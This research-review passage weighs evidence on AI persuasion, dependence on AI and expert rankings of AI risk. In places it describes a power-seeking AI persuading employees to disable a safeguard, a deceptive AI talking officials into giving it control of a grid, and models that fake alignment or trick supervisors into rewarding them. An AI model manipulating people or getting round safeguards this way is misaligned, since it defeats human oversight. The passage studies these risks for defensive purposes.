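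The low scores in the first report fit the argument about attention, because ChatGPT makes posts easier to write but doesn't bring them readers. However, OpenAI sees only its own users and can report only the operations it detects, so a very successful operation might not appear in its reports.

Independent researchers can't easily check whether persuasion in experiments carries over to everyday use, because a realistic test means deceiving the public. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) examines the persuasive tactics of AI accounts that posed as ordinary Reddit users in a field experiment that ended early.

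### Reach times effect

The laboratory results and the missing evidence in the wild are easier to reconcile with a simple multiplication:

> average shift in a population = share of people reached × average effect on those people

An often-repeated figure for the first term is 73 in 8,000. Researchers at Yale used a Facebook advert to offer people a dollar to chat with an AI about politics. The advert went to 8,000 people, and 73 of them exchanged at least two rounds of messages. This account comes from 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu that summarises a news feature in *Science*. The advert was probably part of the work of Chen and colleagues, a Yale team including Kalla that estimated the cost of getting voters to talk to a chatbot.

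About 0.9% of people therefore accepted. If each of them moved by 21 points, as in Kalla's open conversation, average opinion among all 8,000 would move by 0.19 points. The table applies the same calculation to other routes, using a hypothetical reach for the assistants.

| Route | Share reached | Effect on those reached | Shift in the whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid advert for a political chat | 0.9% | 21 points | 0.19 points |
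| AI texts, counting everyone who replies | 1.7% | 21 points | 0.36 points |
| AI texts, counting only those who stay for an hour | 0.17% to 0.34% | 21 points | 0.04 to 0.07 points |
| Hidden argument in an assistant that half the population uses | 50% | 1 point | 0.5 points |
| Hidden argument in an assistant that everyone uses | 100% | 1 point | 1 point |

In a country of 10 million voters, the paid advert would produce about 19,000 extra supporters of a policy. An assistant that raised support among its users by one percentage point would produce more than that once about 19% of the population used it, and up to 100,000 if everyone did.

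The "up to" is needed because Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, so everyone could shift toward its position. Someone promoting one side would find that many users already agreed. If half did, the assistant's 1-point effect would shrink to about half a point, and the effects of the advert and the texts would shrink too. The 1-point effect may also be zero, given the margin of error. The 21-point effect is much better established, but most of the effect of a single conversation fades within months. An assistant, however, could repeat its argument for years.

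Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods, even though chatbots were no more persuasive than campaign videos in their experiments. But the lower cost doesn't help an outside campaign much. The team found ordinary methods much easier to expand, because buying more advertising is easier than finding more people willing to chat. They expected the risk to grow as chatbots became more widely used.

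#### Who already has the reach

The multiplication favours whoever controls an assistant that people already use. That could be the company that makes it, a government that can give the company orders, or an employee who secretly changes its instructions. None of them needs the most persuasive model, so for someone worried about a group entrenching itself, who owns and oversees popular assistants is a bigger concern than whether a rival has better persuasive techniques.

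*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) describes 7,500 conversations in which scripted users, identical except for a randomly assigned political identity, asked popular assistants about subjects such as abortion, climate change and Catalan independence. Each assistant had its own political alignment, whether or not anyone planned it, and this could change between versions. Users see only their own conversations, so they have no way of noticing this.

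Auditors can use scripted users to detect a slant that an owner has built into an assistant, which makes these tests a practical defence. An owner who slanted an assistant on every political subject would seriously risk exposure. A slant on one obscure regulation would be harder to catch, because an auditor would have to think to ask about it.

Outsiders can get some of the same reach by changing what assistants find when they look something up. Jordan Haines, of the liberal-leaning candidate recruitment group Run for Something, told Marketplace (*Candidates campaign for AI attention*, 2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. Haines leads a team that built a system to influence those answers, and so has a reason to be enthusiastic. Rival candidates can use the same methods, so some of their efforts should cancel out, which wouldn't happen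 if the assistant's owner took a side.

### Where the field result stops

Kalla's result is the best evidence so far about hidden political persuasion in everyday use, and it should lower estimates of how much an ordinary chatbot can shift opinion by slipping in arguments. It covers one chatbot and one economic policy over eight weeks. The effect would reach 0.22 SD after a year if it kept accumulating at the same rate, but there's no evidence that it would keep accumulating that way. People might stop noticing the arguments, or get tired of them and switch to another product.

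People also ask chatbots for advice, and someone who does is already giving the chatbot the attention that campaigns struggle to get. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a study of shopping, hints that this matters. About 61% of participants chose a sponsored product when the chatbot could promote it in any way, compared with 41% when it had to conceal its intent. Concealment weakened persuasion here too, but far less than in Kalla's study. The comparison is loose, because some people would have chosen a sponsored product anyway, and choosing a product is much less personal than forming a political opinion. A companion chatbot might be more persuasive still, but Kalla didn't test one.

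Averages are also a poor guide to the takeover path, in which a power-seeking AI needs help from a few particular people. If 100 employees could each disable a safeguard, and an AI had an independent 1% chance of persuading each of them, the chance that at least one would agree is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A survey of all 100 would show almost no average effect. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, since the first employee to report a strange conversation would alert the others. The defence depends on people reporting such approaches and on no employee being able to disable the safeguard alone.

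Much stronger models could be more persuasive in each conversation, as well as reach more people. Kokotajlo argued in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* that many persuasion techniques work only after they have been heavily refined for a particular kind of person. No human has enough conversations to do this, but an AI company has millions. Robb Willer, a Stanford sociologist who began studying AI persuasion before ChatGPT existed, thinks persuasion is already closer to its ceiling than its floor because people have practised it for thousands of years, according to Huxiu. The laboratory finding that AI lost its lead once it had to write as little and as slowly as a human gives Willer's view some support, but doesn't settle the matter, because the models in that experiment hadn't been refined on millions of conversations with similar people.

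### The reply from researchers focused on disempowerment

Researchers who worry about gradual disempowerment can accept nearly all of this evidence, since their case doesn't depend on single persuasive messages. Kulveit and colleagues describe AI systems that come to write, select and pass on most of a culture. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* makes a similar argument about misaligned AI. Such systems could reach a person's allies, constituents and social media feeds as well as the person, who might be unable to avoid AI even by trying. Barnes likewise came to think that *Risks from AI persuasion* had focused too much on whether dangerous persuasion would arrive before AI that can plan strategically. Barnes thought the bigger risk might come after developers had solved alignment in a narrow sense, if people still weren't wise enough to handle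 persuasive technology.

Kalla's experiment supports the reply in one respect, because the comparison group also used a chatbot. If eight weeks with any chatbot changes how people reason or whom they consult, the change would occur in both groups, and the difference between them wouldn't show it. Even a comparison group without chatbots would still read news and talk to friends influenced by AI, so randomising individuals can't measure an effect on a whole society at once. Tadepalli sets aside a related case, an AI that controls a platform's recommendations, and looks only for the direct persuasion that the experiments measure.

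But anyone who dismisses these results as evidence against the cultural path must also dismiss the laboratory results as evidence for it. A researcher worried about disempowerment who cites AI's victory over champion debaters as a warning must also accept the eight-week result as some reassurance. A direct test of the cultural claim would compare whole communities, such as schools or towns that adopt the same assistant at different times, and measure whether their members' beliefs grow more alike, less accurate or harder to correct.

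## Measuring dependence on AI for judgement

A person can come to depend on an AI that never tries to persuade them of anything. Persuasion experiments can't detect this kind of dependence. Surveys of how many people use chatbots can't detect it either, because some heavy users could easily manage without one.

### Use, warranted trust and dependence

A pharmacist who asks an AI about drug interactions 40 times a day uses it heavily. Their trust is warranted if it matches the AI's accuracy, so that they follow its answers on common drugs, where it is accurate, and look up the rare ones it gets wrong. They depend on the AI if they could no longer spot a dangerous answer, or serve customers safely when the system is down.

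How often someone uses AI doesn't show whether they depend on it. A pharmacist who uses it heavily may still know the main drug interactions by heart. Someone who asks a chatbot one question a year, about their pension, may have no way to check the answer and nobody else to ask.

| | Meaning | What researchers would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Asking AI for help | How often people ask, what about, and what they do with the answers |
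| Warranted trust | Relying on AI as far as its accuracy justifies | On questions with known answers, how often people accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice |
| Dependence | Being unable to check AI or do without it | How people cope when the AI disappears or makes planted errors, whether they have another source, and how long they would need to recover |

Measuring trust takes two numbers: how often a person accepts correct advice and how often they reject incorrect advice. A person could score perfectly on either one without judging the advice, by accepting everything or rejecting everything.

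It also matters what people rely on AI for. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses "belief offloading" for cases such as endorsing a claim mainly because an AI endorsed it. Letting an AI pick a shop is a harmless example. The paper distinguishes such local cases from those that alter a person's wider network of beliefs.

### Signs of dependence in real conversations

The first large-scale study of how AI assistants might disempower people in everyday use comes from Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Douglas and Duvenaud, had also written the disempowerment paper. They used AI models to screen and rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for three ways in which a conversation might disempower the user:

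- *Reality distortion*: the AI could leave the user with false beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is plotting against them.
- *Value judgement distortion*: the user hands moral judgements to the AI, for example by asking it whether they are a good person.
- *Action distortion*: the user lets the AI make or script personal decisions, such as what to write in a break-up message.

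Reality distortion was the most common severe form, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two each occurred at rates between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Including moderate cases raised the rate to about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those on health. It stayed below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use.

These figures describe conversations that could do harm. Signs of actual harm were rarer: in 0.048% of conversations the user appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they appeared to have done something that didn't fit their values. Some users had sent a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it, saying "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret taking advice may never go back to tell the chatbot.

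In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when users had acted on advice against their own values, but not when they had adopted a false belief. A company that relies on customer satisfaction would therefore miss cases in which users don't notice the problem. The share of risky conversations in this sample grew between late 2024 and late 2025, though Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

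Rates this low are sensitive to small errors. The rating model came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and a "moderate" conversation labelled "severe" counts as within one level. If the model rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%.

The study also counts conversations rather than people. If severe reality distortion occurred at random, someone who talks to Claude three times a day, or about 1,100 times a year, would have a 57% chance of encountering it at least once that year. It almost certainly isn't random, because users in distress are at much higher risk. The same rate could therefore reflect a few people who are in serious trouble every day, which would call for a very different response than a risk spread evenly across users.

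Dependence appears in the study only as a warning sign, alongside emotional attachment, vulnerability and treating the AI as an authority. At the severe level, users say they can't get through the day without the AI. Of 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe dependence, about a quarter came from people whose other sources of support had collapsed.

This method finds people who talk about their dependence, so the water manager who asks only for good news would look like an ordinary, satisfied user. Sharma and colleagues also deliberately leave out most lost skills, because they think a lost skill matters only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on their own values. In their view, a sailor who forgets how to steer by the stars but has satellite navigation hasn't lost any power.

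### Whether people can tell good advice from bad

Experiments can measure trust more precisely because researchers know the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then had them discuss five of the questions with an adviser. The AI always argued for the right answer in some groups and for the wrong answer in others.

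People learned which AIs to trust only if they found out the correct answer after each conversation. With this feedback, they adopted the answer of an AI with a good record 67% of the time, and of one with a bad record 21% of the time. Without it, they were no less likely to adopt the answer of the AI with the bad record (48%) than of the one with the good record (38%). People trusted the AIs at first and became less trusting only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

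Even with feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 61% of people on the first experiment's final question, which each participant had been unsure about. Across all groups, average confidence on that question rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. Participants noticed that the bad adviser was often wrong but couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or misleading them on purpose. This matters for the takeover path because people who mistake deception for error may not raise the alarm.

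Most of these questions were hard, so participants had little knowledge to help them resist the AI's influence. But people also seem to give up knowledge they have. In five experiments, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) gave participants access to AI advice that was usually wrong. They almost stopped admitting ignorance and grew more confident. When accuracy wasn't rewarded, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right, so some must have given up a right answer for a wrong one. Paying for accuracy made people consult the AI less and overrule it more, which suggests that lack of effort is part of the problem.

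A richer interface may not help people judge an AI's advice, because it can make them agree more whether or not the AI is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. People followed 77% of the correct advice with the richest interface and 68% with the plainest, but they caught only 35% of the errors with the richest, compared with 44% with the plainest.

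### What people can do after working with AI

People often do better while they have AI. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a trial with almost 1,000 management consultants in which those with AI did better on data science tasks than those without. Such results measure the person and the AI together, so researchers have to take the AI away to find out what the person can do alone.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people. In two of them, one group solved fraction problems with a chatbot that had access to the answers, while a control group worked alone. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning and gave both groups three more problems.

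In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for the control group, and skipped 20%, compared with 11%. But the researchers had dropped participants who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants could have stayed in by copying from the chatbot. In the second experiment, the researchers fixed this by testing participants before they had access to the AI. The gap in problems solved shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

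How people used the chatbot seems to matter more than whether they had it. Participants who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems, those who asked for hints solved 76%, and those who ignored it solved 89%. The three groups had scored about the same on the first test. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so differences in motivation could explain part of the result. Liu and colleagues also paid participants the same whether or not their answers were right, so some may have been annoyed at losing the chatbot and stopped trying. Participants were tested only minutes later, so the study can't show whether any effect lasted.

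Other trials mostly concern people who are learning something new:

- *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers learned a new task. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it and saved no significant time. The ones who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest.
- *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews a trial in which school pupils practised mathematics with unrestricted AI. They did better in practice but worse afterwards than pupils without AI. A version that guided pupils step by step largely removed the harm.
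- In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people improved less at logic puzzles when AI help was cheap than when they had none, but the difference was small enough that it could easily be chance.

The review also covers a study by Karny and colleagues that found no later loss of skill. The evidence is thinner for experienced professionals. A study of endoscopists (doctors who examine the digestive system with a camera) raised concern by comparing their results before and after they began working with AI, but other things may have changed over the same period.

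Together these trials support the claim that people learn less when AI does the work for them. They are much weaker evidence that AI destroys skills people already have. Reduced learning alone might be enough to cause trouble for a society, though slowly, because the experts who can check an AI today will retire and their replacements will have trained with AI from the start.

### Two weeks without AI

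A more direct test of dependence is to ask people to stop using AI. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They asked half to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and recorded lapses.

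Of the 306 people in the 14-day group, 263 finished the study and 214 of those never lapsed. The group's working hours didn't change significantly. They saw more people in person and became slightly less lonely (by 0.10 SD), and some said they had asked friends, family or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI. Two weeks after the study ended, they reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives (by 0.18 SD each).

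This is the best evidence that ordinary users aren't yet helpless without AI. But Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which would have excluded anyone who thought they couldn't cope without it. They also measured how many hours participants worked but not the quality of their work. And other people could still use AI, so a colleague who answered a participant's question may have asked ChatGPT first.

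### When many people rely on the same systems

In a June 2026 paper on epistemic risks, Yang and colleagues treat dependence on AI as a problem for whole societies. They identify three ways AI could make a society worse at forming beliefs: persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading (letting a tool do one's thinking), and feedback loops between people and AI systems. They expect each to make the others worse. For instance, a person who has stopped checking claims should be easier to mislead, and what that person then writes may help train the next model. They also think AI could greatly improve how societies reason, but don't expect this to happen by default.

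#### Ideas becoming more alike

Yang and colleagues write that feedback loops already make ideas more alike. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) also points to growing evidence that AI draws people towards common ideas and forms of expression. Much of this evidence comes from laboratory tasks, which may not reflect how people form opinions outside the lab.

Uniformity can be harmful even if AI improves each person's answers. Suppose ten doctors each ask a different colleague the same question, and each colleague is independently wrong 5% of the time. The chance that all ten doctors hear a wrong answer is about one in ten trillion. If they all ask one AI that is wrong 1% of the time, each doctor is less likely to hear a wrong answer, but the chance that all ten do is one in a hundred. The doctors would then all agree, so they would have no reason to check the answer.

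#### Beliefs that become fixed

Feedback could also make a society overconfident. Suppose many users tell an AI that a policy works. The AI learns from what they say and later tells one of them that the policy works. That user takes the answer as independent support, although it is partly based on their own opinion.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, turned this into a mathematical model. Users gather their own evidence about some quantity and share their beliefs with one AI, which combines them and reports back. A trust of 1 means giving the other party's belief the same weight as one's own. The group settles permanently on a false value if

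> number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

With 100 users and a trust of 0.2 in each direction, the product is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4. Every trip from users to AI and back then multiplies the borrowed confidence by four, and it soon outweighs any new evidence. With a trust of 0.05 the product is 0.25, so the borrowed confidence shrinks with each trip and the group finds the truth.

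The condition may be harder to meet with millions of users than it looks, because people and AI systems may give each individual much less weight in a large crowd. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users. It shows that the final belief is wrong, but the error could be small.

Qiu and colleagues used a small language model to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an "authority" that drew its views from theirs. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for young people, the group ended up near one extreme. The simulated people were copies of one model and had no new evidence to consider, so they may have agreed far more readily than real people would.

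For real-world evidence, the team analysed about 838,000 conversations that people had with OpenAI models over a year, measuring how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages were. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. It also took a downward turn after each of three model updates, as the hypothesis predicts. When the team followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

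That is a real observation, but only of what people typed, and a person who asks about fewer political topics hasn't necessarily changed their politics. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. Nobody in this work has observed a population locking in a false belief because of AI. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, find a similar state of low diversity as reliance on AI grows, but again only in a simulation, which uses three variables to represent human thinking, data quality and model ability.

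### The case for deferring to AI

People have always relied on things they can't check. Few patients understand how a blood test works, and passengers don't inspect the engine before a flight. A person who insisted on verifying everything would know very little. Depending on a reliable source is often worthwhile, so a measure that counted all such dependence as harm would misclassify much of what people do every day.

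The experiment with 75% accurate advice supports this view. Participants overruled the AI in 30.5% of cases, and in about two-thirds of those the AI had been right. Their final accuracy was about 64%, compared with the 75% they would have reached by always agreeing with the AI. These participants trusted the AI too little, which someone concerned only with excessive trust would miss.

Davidson goes further, arguing that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that well-aligned AI could be better on every count. Refusing to hand it decisions could then be a grave mistake, rather like letting a ten-year-old make important decisions. Davidson isn't troubled if politicians ask such an AI which laws to pass, or if people can no longer follow much of their culture without its help. Davidson judges decisions by whether they are good for people and are ones they would have wanted.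 By that standard, handing over a decision can increase people's control over what happens to them.

One reply is that AI differs from earlier instruments. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) argues that older technology generally left people responsible for interpreting and validating results, while AI can find the evidence, weigh it and recommend what to do. A doctor who reads a thermometer, for example, still has to choose the treatment. But this is a difference of degree, since patients have long let doctors do all of this for them. It means that more depends on the AI being right, but it doesn't show that deferring to AI is wrong.

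Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, distinguishes between receiving truths from a reliable source and understanding why they are true, and argues that a society needs both. Not every patient needs to understand a blood test, as long as someone can.

### Conditions for safe deference

Davidson's argument is about well-aligned AI, and Davidson wants strong evidence of alignment before people hand over control. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether people will still be able to judge that evidence when it arrives. Deference seems safe when people can check the AI's accuracy, have sources independent of it, and can stop relying on it.

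To decide sensibly when to defer to an AI, people need to know roughly how accurate it is on the question at hand. In the advice experiment, people accepted 72% of the correct advice and caught 39% of the errors. If those rates stayed the same, they would do better by always agreeing as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. If the AI was right only 40% of the time, they would do better by using their own judgement, which would make them right 52% of the time. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that people can learn how accurate an AI is from quick feedback but not from conversation alone. People soon find out whether a weather forecast was right or a piece of code works, but they find out much later whether career advice was good, and some political questions never get a clear answer.

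A second opinion is worth little if it comes from the same model or from someone who consulted it. In Qiu and colleagues' model, the problem arises when users treat the AI as a source independent of themselves. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns of "monocultures" that favour certain ways of gathering and judging evidence. Using several companies' systems would help only if they made different mistakes, and they might not, because they are trained on much the same text.

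**The ability to withdraw.** Copying others is easier than learning for oneself, so it spreads until too few people are learning anything new, and the group ends up no better off than if nobody had copied. Social learning theorists call this Rogers' paradox. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes earlier work by Collins and colleagues, which found that the same thing can happen when people copy an AI, but that the paradox disappears if people can override the AI and relearn for themselves after it fails them. This result is theoretical and assumes that people notice the failure and still know how to learn.

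Not everyone has to meet these conditions personally. A passenger can safely depend on engineers who check the aircraft, and on regulators who can ground it. For a society, the important figures are how many people can still do a job or judge its results without AI, and how long it would take to train more. Studies of individual users can't supply those figures. A hospital or ministry could begin to collect them by switching its AI off for one day each year and noting which work stops.

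## Finding out how much attention the problems already get

One more researcher may achieve less on a serious problem that many people already study than on a smaller one that few do. To rank persuasion and dependence, it therefore helps to know how worried experts are about them, who already works on them, and what AI companies have promised to do.

### A panel of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, is the broadest recent comparison of AI risks. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and read one another's anonymous reasons between rounds. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three.

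For each risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would take no new precautions, and once assuming they would take sensible and affordable ones. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew well, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

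| Risk | What it covers | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new precautions | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| False information | AI that spreads falsehoods by accident | 12.8% (confidence interval 8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |
| Loss of consensus reality | Personalised falsehoods that leave people without shared facts | More than 5% | 5% to 10% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | Misplaced trust in AI, including emotional dependence | More than 5% | 5% to 10% |
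| Loss of human agency | Handing key decisions to AI until people lose control or mental skills | More than 5% | 5% to 10% |
| Misalignment | AI that pursues its own goals against human ones | About 17% | About 9% |
| Dangerous capabilities | AI able to cause mass harm, for example by hacking, designing weapons or manipulating people | 21.5% | 12% |

The study's text gives only a range for loss of human agency. Experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with precautions, and loss of agency wasn't among the five above 10%, so its estimate is between 5% and 10%. The 17% figure for misalignment is the estimate without precautions, calculated by adding back the 8 points that experts thought precautions would remove.

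Misalignment therefore looks more likely than false information to cause a catastrophe, but the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. By average severity, however, false information ranked fifth of the 24 risks and misalignment wasn't in the top five, presumably because experts gave false information a larger chance of serious harm short of catastrophe. So which of the two ranks higher depends on whether one cares mainly about the worst outcomes or about expected harm.

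The 12.8% figure also covers less than it seems to, because MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines false information as only the errors that AI makes or spreads inadvertently. Using chatbots for government propaganda would fall under disinformation, and using them for scams would fall under fraud. Persuasion by a power-seeking AI could fall under misalignment or dangerous capabilities. Experts gave dangerous capabilities a single rating, so we can't tell how much of its 21.5% came from persuasion rather than weapons or hacking.

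#### A loose meaning of "catastrophic"

Experts could call an outcome catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some AI-related risks already cost more than that each year. Even $100 billion is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year, and a society can recover from such a loss.

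The scale also covered harms that nobody can count in deaths or dollars. It classed a "global breakdown of truth and trust" and the permanent entrenchment of an authoritarian government as catastrophic. When a risk could do several kinds of harm, MIT FutureTech, the group that led the study, told experts to rate it by the most severe. An expert who thought AI might cost the world economy $150 billion through bad information could therefore give that the same rating as permanent authoritarian rule. The researchers acknowledge that such rule might be closer in badness to 100 million deaths than to one million.

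The panel's scale counted a breakdown of trust as a catastrophe in itself. In most accounts of how worse beliefs could lead to an existential catastrophe, that breakdown is only a step on the way, and something else has to go wrong afterwards. The 12.8% is therefore not an estimate of the chance that false information will kill humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, which is presumably much lower. The researchers point to forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths, where estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

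The risks also can't simply be added together, because they overlap, as MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) notes. A single deceptive AI that talked officials into giving it control of a power grid could count under four or five headings. This rules out the formula for independent risks, which would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, if each of 18 risks had a 10% chance of causing one.

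#### Why concern and severity came apart

The researchers also asked all 272 experts to pick up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities tied at 21.6%, or about 59 people each. If every expert had picked three of the 24 risks at random, about 12.5% would have picked each risk.

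So two of the five most common worries were about what people believe. Overreliance was the eighth most common worry but ranked only twentieth by severity. The researchers suggest that people may worry more about prominent risks outside their own field, or that the severity scale misses part of what bothers them. The rankings may also differ because all the experts chose their main concerns, but only those who claimed relevant expertise rated severity. Specialists in overreliance might be less alarmed because they know more about it, or because they are thinking of its everyday harms, such as a patient following bad medical advice.

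The scale is poorly suited to measuring slow losses. Experts had to judge harm by 2030, and a profession that stops training replacements may take decades to disappear. The researchers add that people can more easily picture a cyberattack crossing a damage threshold than a gradual social change doing so. A low severity score for overreliance is therefore decent evidence about the next five years but weak evidence about gradual disempowerment.

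Experts who volunteer for a study of AI risks are also likely to be more worried than other experts. The researchers note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. About 79% of the participants who reported their region came from Europe or North America, and only nine participants said they worked at a frontier AI company.

### What technical researchers wanted to fund

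The Delphi panel judged how bad each risk was and left open whether anyone could reduce it. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, came closer to the question a funder faces. Between December 2024 and March 2025, they asked specialists to rate research areas from 1 to 5 on two statements:

- *Importance*: solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion of damage.
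- *Tractability*: an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress.

They multiplied the two averages to get a score out of 25. Of 105 areas, 76 received enough ratings to be ranked.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score | Rank | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 3 | 4 |
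| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 4 | 9 |
| Controlling models that may be untrustworthy | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 | 15 | 4 |
| Better ways to learn what people value on reflection | 3.60 | 3.67 | 13.20 | 43 | 9 to 10 |
| Human-AI interaction and collaboration | 3.20 | 3.50 | 11.20 | 57 | 4 to 5 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself to outside computers | 4.00 | 2.75 | 11.00 | 58 | 4 |

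The area that included persuasion ranked third, but it also covered deception, scheming and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it). Researchers study those three mainly because of the risk of AI takeover. A rater who cared only about scheming would have given the area top marks, so its rank shows support for testing models for dangerous abilities in general.

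The score also rests on four people's ratings. If one of them had rated the area's importance 3 instead of 5, the score would have fallen to 18.06 and the area would have tied for eighth place.

No area was specifically about human reliance on AI. The closest was human-AI interaction, which included how AI may change people's decisions but also the design of interfaces and teamwork. Research on what people value on reflection, which is relevant to Dai's worry that an assistant could corrupt its user's values, ranked 43rd.

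O'Brien and colleagues didn't list collective epistemics because they excluded governance and work on social factors from the start, so that they could compare technical work on models and their immediate surroundings. One area they did list, on ways to prevent AI from concentrating power, received too few ratings to be ranked. Few ratings may mean that an area is unimportant or that it has few specialists.

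The respondents also differed greatly from the Delphi panel. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 people, many of whom had written leading papers in the areas on the list, and 53 took part. Of the 43 who described their background, 84% came from machine learning or computer science and 7% from policy. People rated areas they knew, often their own, and because the survey was anonymous, nobody could check whether they favoured their own areas. A panel of psychologists and media scholars would probably have ranked the areas differently, but it would have had its own biases.

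### People and money

Takeover-related work is easier to count than work on beliefs, because much of it happens in organisations set up to do it. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field's growth, estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on related work such as policy. He counted staff at organisations that describe their work as AI safety, so the estimate probably leaves out academics who do similar research under another name. It also includes people whose work has little to do with takeover.

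Nobody seems to have made a comparable count for persuasion, dependence and collective epistemics, so any figure is partly a guess. Six people wrote the disempowerment paper and 30 wrote the 2026 paper on epistemic risks. If nobody worked on both papers and each person spent a quarter of their time on the subject, that would equal nine full-time researchers. Teams at AI companies, universities and the UK AI Security Institute add more. The AI safety field plausibly has 20 to 100 full-time people working on these problems, though the true number could be outside that range.

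If 300 to 500 of the 600 technical researchers work on problems related to takeover, they outnumber the people working on beliefs and judgement by between 3 to 1 and 25 to 1. It is fairly safe to say that more people work on takeover, but the ratio depends heavily on how their work is classified. A study of whether a model deceives its overseers could count towards either group.

Figures for grants are just as patchy. O'Brien and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, then one of the field's largest funders, planned to spend $40 million on 21 research topics, an average of about $1.9 million each, through a single call for proposals that closed in April 2025. The topics included models that fake agreement with their training and models that hide dangerous behaviour. None was about AI persuading the public or people's growing reliance on AI, although one covered AI that tricks its human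 supervisors into rewarding it.

The closest equivalent for work on persuasion and epistemic dependence was much smaller. In 2025 the Future of Life Foundation, a non-profit that starts new organisations, ran a 12-week fellowship on AI tools for human reasoning, with stipends of $25,000 to $50,000. Even with several dozen fellows, the stipends would have cost no more than a few million dollars. Neither sum is a yearly total for its field, and both leave out what AI companies pay their own researchers, which may well exceed all the grants.

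Related problems seem to get more attention outside AI safety. Political scientists have studied propaganda for generations, psychologists study misinformation, and education researchers study what pupils learn with and without help. Researchers in these fields ran several of the best experiments on AI persuasion. But their funding can disappear quickly. In April 2025, the US National Science Foundation cancelled many existing grants, including some for misinformation research.

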